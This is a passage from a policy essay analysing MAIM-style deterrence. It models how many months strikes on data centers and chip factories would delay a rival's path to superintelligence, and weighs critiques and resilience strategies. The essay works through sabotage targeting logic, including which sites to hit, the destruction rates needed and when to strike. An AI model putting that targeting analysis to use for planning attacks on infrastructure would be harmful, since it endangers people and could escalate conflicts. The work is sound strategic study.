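Attacking chip production instead raised the peak delay almost tenfold. Choussat counts at most about ten factories that make or package the most advanced AI chips. He estimates that losing them would remove more than 90 percent of new capacity for years, even if the makers of memory and chipmaking machines were unharmed. Time would be a bigger obstacle to rebuilding than money, because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could pay for everything TSMC had invested in the previous three years.

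An attack on chip production works best early, when most of the chips the country will need do not yet exist. By the time the country is close to superintelligence, it has already installed most of them. Attacking data centers as well makes the country depend on new chips again. In the model, this combination kept late attacks effective, though it did not raise the peak delay much.

The longest delays came from attacks that never stopped. In this scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing capacity, cuts chip production, and then destroys 90 percent of the new capacity that comes into service each month. If 10 percent of the planned chips are made and 10 percent of those survive, the country gets 1 percent of the new capacity it had planned.

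A much simpler calculation shows why the scenarios differ. Suppose national capacity would have tripled every year. Let *s* be the share of existing capacity that survives and *p* the share of planned new capacity that enters service and survives. The country reaches the level it had planned for year *x* in year *t*, when

> *s* + *p*(3^*t* − 1) = 3^*x*

The table gives the delay, *t* − *x*, in months. It counts only chips and leaves out improvements in algorithms, so these are not Choussat's own figures.

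| Attack | Level due in 1 month | Level due in 1 year | Level due in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing capacity | 7 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 90% of chip production | 6 | 21 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both, plus 90% of all new capacity | 49 | 50 | 50 |

Cutting chip production delays a level due in one year about seven times as long as destroying data centers does. Doing both adds little to the longest delay that cutting production alone causes, but it greatly lengthens the delay for a level due in one month. Choussat found the same pattern.

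The figures for chip production depend heavily on how much production survives. If the attack cut production by 80 percent instead of 90, the 21 months would fall to 14. The four-year column also assumes that production stays 90 percent below plan for more than six years, which is longer than rebuilding the factories should take.

### How one to five years fits with a limit of three

Choussat also reports that no scenario produced a delay of more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. By then the country has most of the chips it needs, and its software is improving quickly. The longer delays in his overall range of one to five years require an earlier attack, which can stop the country from getting those chips.

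Strikes on chip production work best years before anyone can show that a rival is close to superintelligence. An attacker who waits for strong evidence has to destroy dozens of data centers as well as chip production, for a delay of at most three years.

The lower end of the range, one year, is Choussat's rough figure for extensive attacks, but destroying data centers alone could cause a delay of only a few months (first row of the table).

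Few other estimates cover a whole country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed wartime delays for the United Arab Emirates, but those delays apply to buildings, not to an AI capability.

### Pooling what survives

After a major attack, a government could take over the surviving computing capacity and give it to the leading developer. Choussat assumes this developer would receive 90 percent of the country's remaining capacity and of all later additions, and would use all of it for research and training. In his model, pooling capacity this way in the same month as the attack nearly canceled the effect of hitting both data centers and chip production.

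Pooling has such a large effect because the leading developer normally uses only a small part of the country's computing capacity. Choussat assumed that the developer initially used 37 percent of its own capacity to serve customers. If it had a fifth of the national total, that would leave 12.6 percent of the total for research and training.

If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's computing capacity, including 90 percent of the developer's, the developer's research capacity falls from 12.6 to about 1.3 percent of the original national total. Pooling then raises it to 90 percent of the surviving capacity, or 9 percent of the original total, so the developer has lost less than a third of its research capacity overall.

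With these shares, pooling would reduce the delay from the combined attack from 25 months to less than four, and the delay from continuing attacks from 50 months to about 26. An attacker would have to destroy at least 86 percent of the country's computing to leave the leading project with less research capacity than before.

An attack on chip production alone could help the leading project, because all existing data centers would remain available for pooling. In the same example, pooling would immediately raise the project's research capacity about sevenfold. For almost three years, the project would have more computing than originally planned, even with chip production down by 90 percent. Choussat gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that alarms the US government into pooling, leaving the leading American lab with more computing than if China had done nothing.

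In practice, pooling would take longer and yield less than this. The government would have to combine different kinds of chips in many places, and a pool like that would suit experiments and reinforcement learning better than a large pretraining run. It would also take computing away from businesses and other customers across the country, and the developers would lose the income from those customers.

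A more basic problem is that pooling helps only if the government has not already done it. Choussat expects that the same fears that would lead a rival to attack would also push governments toward nationalization. A country that had pooled its computing before the attack would have no reserve to draw on. The combined attack in the simple calculation would then delay the pooled project by the full 25 months, though that project would have been much further ahead to begin with.

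### Whether anyone would keep building

The model assumes that the country keeps building data centers on its original schedule, whatever that costs. Choussat acknowledges that attacks would probably frighten off private investors and insurers, and treats his results as applying to a government determined to race ahead anyway.

Investors have reason to worry about attacks on data centers. *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), by the investment-data company PitchBook, warns that trillions of dollars of data center investment are increasingly exposed to security risks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening an American data center a year late costs more than 5 percent of its total value. Destruction could cost an investor nearly all of that value, so a 5 percent chance of losing the site would reduce its expected value about as much as a year's delay. Investors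 would probably fear much worse odds after a campaign that destroyed 90 percent of the country's data centers.

If investment fell, the delay would be longer than the model predicts, especially after attacks on data centers alone. If growth depended on surviving capacity, the three-month delay in the first row of the table would rise to the 25 months calculated earlier.

A government would have to spend a lot to replace all the private money, but it could support one leading project for less, particularly if it also pooled the surviving chips.

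### Whether the attacks could continue

The longest delays depend on the attacker destroying 90 percent of new capacity every month. If it destroyed only half, the 50 months in the table would fall to about 33.

Large data centers are easy to find in satellite images. But Choussat estimates that an attacker would have to hit several dozen data centers and chip factories, and a single site might have several buildings or power connections that each require a separate strike. He expects the defender to respond by spreading its projects among protected facilities, and Yandex dispersed its equipment after far smaller attacks. A constant 90 percent rate is therefore probably too high for a long campaign against a major power, so the model probably overstates the delay.

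### How fast software improves

Faster software progress shortens the delay even under continuing attacks. For a level due in one year, the 50-month delay would fall to about 24 months if algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, and to 14 months if efficiency grew tenfold a year.

These figures leave out any slowdown in research caused by the attack. Choussat's model includes one, but he also assumes that AI will increasingly speed up its own development. He says that as long as this feedback continues, countries cannot hold off superintelligence indefinitely by destroying computing capacity. If the feedback is weak, an attack could cause a longer delay than he found.

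*Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage would do little to stop some algorithmic advances because they do not depend on large clusters in particular places. Choussat's model treats efficiency gains as equally useful at every scale. But if many future improvements help more in larger runs, like some that Gundlach and colleagues studied, a country that had lost most of its chips would also lose some of those gains, and the delay would be longer than in his model.

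### China's share of the world's computing

Choussat starts with China holding about 14 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. He reduces this to 9 percent by the date of the attack because he expects the United States to have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.

If China kept its 14 percent, it would have about 56 percent more computing capacity than he assumed. With capacity tripling each year, China would reach any given level about five months sooner, with or without an attack. The delay from losing a fixed percentage of its capacity would hardly change, though an attacker would have to destroy more chips to reach that percentage.

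The source of the extra computing matters more. If China got the extra computing by importing or smuggling Nvidia chips, it would depend more on factories in Taiwan, and an attack on those factories would delay China for longer. If the extra chips came from Chinese factories, the attacker would have to hit those factories too.

This dependence also makes it harder for China to use such an attack against the United States. Choussat considers a successful Chinese attack almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, and its military is less able to fight far from home. Destroying the factories that supply American developers would cut off many of China's own best chips. If the United States then retaliated against Chinese data centers, China could end up further behind than before it attacked.

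## Whether the achievable delay is enough to deter

Deterrence by denial means convincing a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment means convincing it that it will be harmed in other ways even if the project succeeds. David Abecassis of MIRI gives the examples of arming an ally so that an invader expects to lose, which is denial, and threatening the invader with economic sanctions, which is punishment.

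MAIM is mainly a proposal for deterrence by denial. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe sabotaging a threatening AI project as relatively easy and expect a rival to disable it before it nears completion. But the last item on their list of possible attacks, broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, is a form of punishment.

Whether MAIM is a threat of denial or of punishment depends on how long sabotage can delay a project. If sabotage can hold the project back until its rivals catch up, the project fails in its purpose and the threat is denial. If the project only finishes a few months late, sabotage is more like a punishment, and the attacker has to threaten something worse. Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, but it may not deter unless it makes failure nearly certain.

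### How likely failure has to be

Abecassis argues that a mere delay would matter little to a state that believes it is competing for world dominance. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps show how much denial such a state would need to face. The paper uses it for a country considering a nuclear first strike. If *V* is the prize, π the chance of success, *D* the damage suffered on failure and *I* the cost of trying, the attempt is worth

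> π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Waiting is worth zero, so the attempt pays only if the prize exceeds

> (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

The same formula can describe a state deciding whether to race for superintelligence. Suppose the project costs 1 unit and has an 80 percent chance of success. With no punishment, racing is worthwhile if the prize exceeds 1.25 units. If expected sabotage halves the chance of success, the threshold rises only to 2.5. Adding a punishment of 10 units for failure raises the threshold to 17.5. Without punishment, sabotage would have to cut the chance of success to less than 6 percent to have the same effect.

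Abecassis acknowledges that a risk-averse government might avoid a project that would probably fail, even if the prize justified the risk. But fear of a rival could make it take risks it would normally refuse. The formula includes no loss from waiting, and a state that expects to be dominated if it waits will race for a smaller prize than the formula implies.

*Strategic Preemption* also argues that punishment cannot work in an AI race as it does between nuclear powers, because the winner would be too strong for the loser to retaliate. Any punishment would have to come before the project finished. Even a short delay could therefore help by giving the rival more time to threaten or carry out something worse.

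That argument assumes that the winner dominates almost immediately. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) argues that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most cognitive tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. If so, winning is worth less and a modest delay is more likely to deter, but the rival also has less reason to sabotage the project.

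### Whether the attacks would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a saboteur could be confident of causing even a delay, because nobody knows how well attacks on AI projects would work, the owner can rebuild a site or move the run, and a military project might use underground data centers. On retaliation, they cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

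Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. That could be true of a cyberattack that spoils one run but not of one that closes dozens of data centers. The safest attacks for a saboteur are therefore also likely to cause the shortest delays.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for the research organization RAND, Michael Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The strike model in the previous section involved only several dozen data centers and chip factories, though Mazarr does not list his targets, so the two counts may cover different kinds of sites. Even striking several dozen sites would mean a major war. In *Superintelligence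 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country starting one over activity that looks harmless.

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. This is their strongest answer on the length of the delay. In the previous section's simple calculation, cutting chip production by 90 percent delayed by 21 months a level that was due in one year. But such an attack has to come early, before there is much evidence that it is needed.

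Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, where outsiders can see what is happening. He would have states give up some benefits of advanced AI in return for a threat they could enforce.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that protecting a project takes time and resources away from research. They may overstate the effect of the lost resources alone. If a developer's computing capacity would otherwise triple each year, permanently giving up a tenth of it to pay for protection would put the project about five weeks behind, and giving up half would put it almost eight months behind. The lost time could matter more, since a developer that insisted on finishing underground data centers first might wait years.

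### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, and multiplies three probabilities:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
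| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | 25% |

The second premise already includes the six-month delay. The first two premises alone give a 42 percent chance that China attacks and causes such a delay, whether or not the United States then backs down.

That second premise also combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to cause the delay. Delaney explains the 60 percent mostly in terms of willingness, saying that the strategic reasons are strong but Chinese leaders might find it hard to act on them. If China were 80 percent likely to attack, its attacks would have to cause a six-month delay three times out of four to reach 60 percent overall. If they did so only one time in four, the final figure would fall from 25 percent to about 8 percent.

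Delaney lists methods of attack ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons. He thinks a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years, but he considers such extreme attacks much less likely than cyberattacks. He treats the three premises as largely independent, though he acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

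### What the delay has to buy

A six-month delay could be more than enough for one purpose and far too short for another.

In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI. To catch up through sabotage, China would have to delay American developers by about six months more than it delayed itself. If destroying 90 percent of American computing capacity meant that American developers reached a given AI capability level in 15 months instead of 12, it would close only half the gap.

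Measuring a lead in months can also understate the difference in power. A reply under Wildeford's article points out that a small gap in time becomes a large gap in capability if progress speeds up. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace. Closing half of that lead would still leave the follower behind by two and a half years of progress at that earlier pace.

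**Outlasting a research surge.** Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They say in most projections, such a surge would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to respond. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks.

If the surge takes a year, and a rival needs three months to notice it and one to attack, the rival has eight months in which sabotage could still matter. If the surge takes three weeks, the rival has no time to act. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, so the threat of sabotage might encourage that state to hurry. He doubts there will be one decisive surge, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. A gradual arrival would give a saboteur plenty of time but no obvious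 moment to strike.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants developers to improve AI more slowly so that their work on preventing its risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed laws that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to help improve future ones.

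In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate what such waits would achieve. The table gives his median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

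For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model.

He also modeled a six-week delay to a pretraining run while other research continued. The delay pushed dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A saboteur who forced a 35-day rollback would cause a similar interruption. If the model is even roughly right, spoiling one run would barely slow a developer whose other research continued, and would slow it much less than Amodei's proposed wait.

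By Amodei's standard, a two-to-five-month delay in AI caused by sabotage would be long enough to be useful. But a planned delay lets researchers study the new model with all their equipment working, while after an attack they might have fewer accelerators and a government demanding that they make up lost time. Sabotaging one company also wouldn't slow the others.

Lifland thinks even a delay of two to five months would be far too short. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja also measure success in years. They want MAIM to hold off destabilizing AI projects until states can move to an arrangement with better verification.

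### Stopping a project or changing its methods

Writing for RAND in 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state would be about as badly off if it stopped as if it were sabotaged, since it would lose its AI program either way. Their objection is even stronger if sabotage causes only a short delay, because a state might lose only a few months by continuing but would certainly lose its program by stopping.

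Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat need not stop the whole program. A saboteur could reserve its harshest attacks for the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, and push the rival toward safer ones. A state would then compare the time it loses by avoiding those methods with the time it expects to lose to sabotage. It should accept the limit if

> months lost by obeying < chance of a successful attack × months lost to the attack

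Lifland's estimates give a rough idea of the left-hand side. Suppose the rival demands a limit like Amodei's waiting period, and obeying would set the developer back either two or five months. The table shows how likely a successful attack would have to be before obeying became the faster choice. The three delays come from the simple calculation in the previous section.

| Months lost to the attack | Obeying costs 2 months | Obeying costs 5 months |
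|---|---|---|
| 3 (90% of capacity destroyed, level due in a year) | 67% | Never |
| 7 (the same attack, level due within weeks) | 29% | 71% |
| 21 (chip production cut by 90%, level due in a year) | 10% | 24% |

Even a delay too short to make a state give up AI could therefore persuade it to accept a modest limit. But if the state expected an intelligence recursion to save it years, the delay would probably not persuade it to give up the recursion altogether.

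The saboteur would also need to know whether the rival was obeying. Abecassis warns that AI will take over research gradually, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But a grid failure is easy to see, while a foreign government would need good spies to learn which model a lab was using for research.

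### Repeated attacks and adaptation

The escalating series of attacks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose could turn a short delay into a long one. If each attack delays a project by three months and the attacker manages one a year, the project makes nine months of progress every 12 months, so a year's work takes 16 months. To stop the project completely, the attacker would need to succeed every three months. In Abecassis's tabletop exercises, sabotage never achieved that.

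The target also learns from each attack. It can fix the weakness, add spares or spread its accelerators among more sites, much as the attacks on Natanz forced the saboteurs to keep changing their methods. If each attack causes a fixed fraction *r* of the delay caused by the one before, the total can never exceed

> delay from the first attack ÷ (1 − *r*)

With a first delay of six months and *r* at 0.5, even an endless series of attacks would delay the project by no more than 12 months. If *r* were 0.8, the limit would be 30 months. A three-year delay would require each attack to cause at least 83 percent as much delay as the one before.

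Escalation can get around that limit, because a missile strike can delay a project longer than the cyberattack before it. But the milder attacks give the target time to prepare for the harsher ones, and each step increases the risk of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja see a benefit even if the target continues its project. They argue that protecting the project and refusing to negotiate would confirm the target's hostile intentions, and that other states could then justify stronger measures.

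### Riding out an attack

Two of the RAND critics have since helped develop strategies intended to reduce the delay a saboteur can cause. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, and does not depend on winning the race or slowing it.

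Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He recommends hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the AI infrastructure, and building in redundancy. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither superpower could expect to escape retaliation by striking first. MAIM instead bases stability on each side's ability to strike first.

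Resilience would weaken MAIM as a threat. If dispersing the training run cut the delay sabotage could cause from seven months to three, a rival demanding a limit that would slow the run by two months would need a 67 percent chance of successful sabotage, up from 29 percent, for the expected delay to match the delay from complying. The rival would also have less reason to carry out the sabotage, because it would face the same risk of retaliation for less than half the delay.

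Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid such measures if rivals could see them as a drastic escalation. If American officials built a dispersed network to survive an attack, Chinese officials might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. The RAND strategies therefore depend on persuading a state that it could survive its rival's success.

That would be hardest during an obvious surge. Rendall and colleagues think a state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A state with a weak AI program would have the fewest other options. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.
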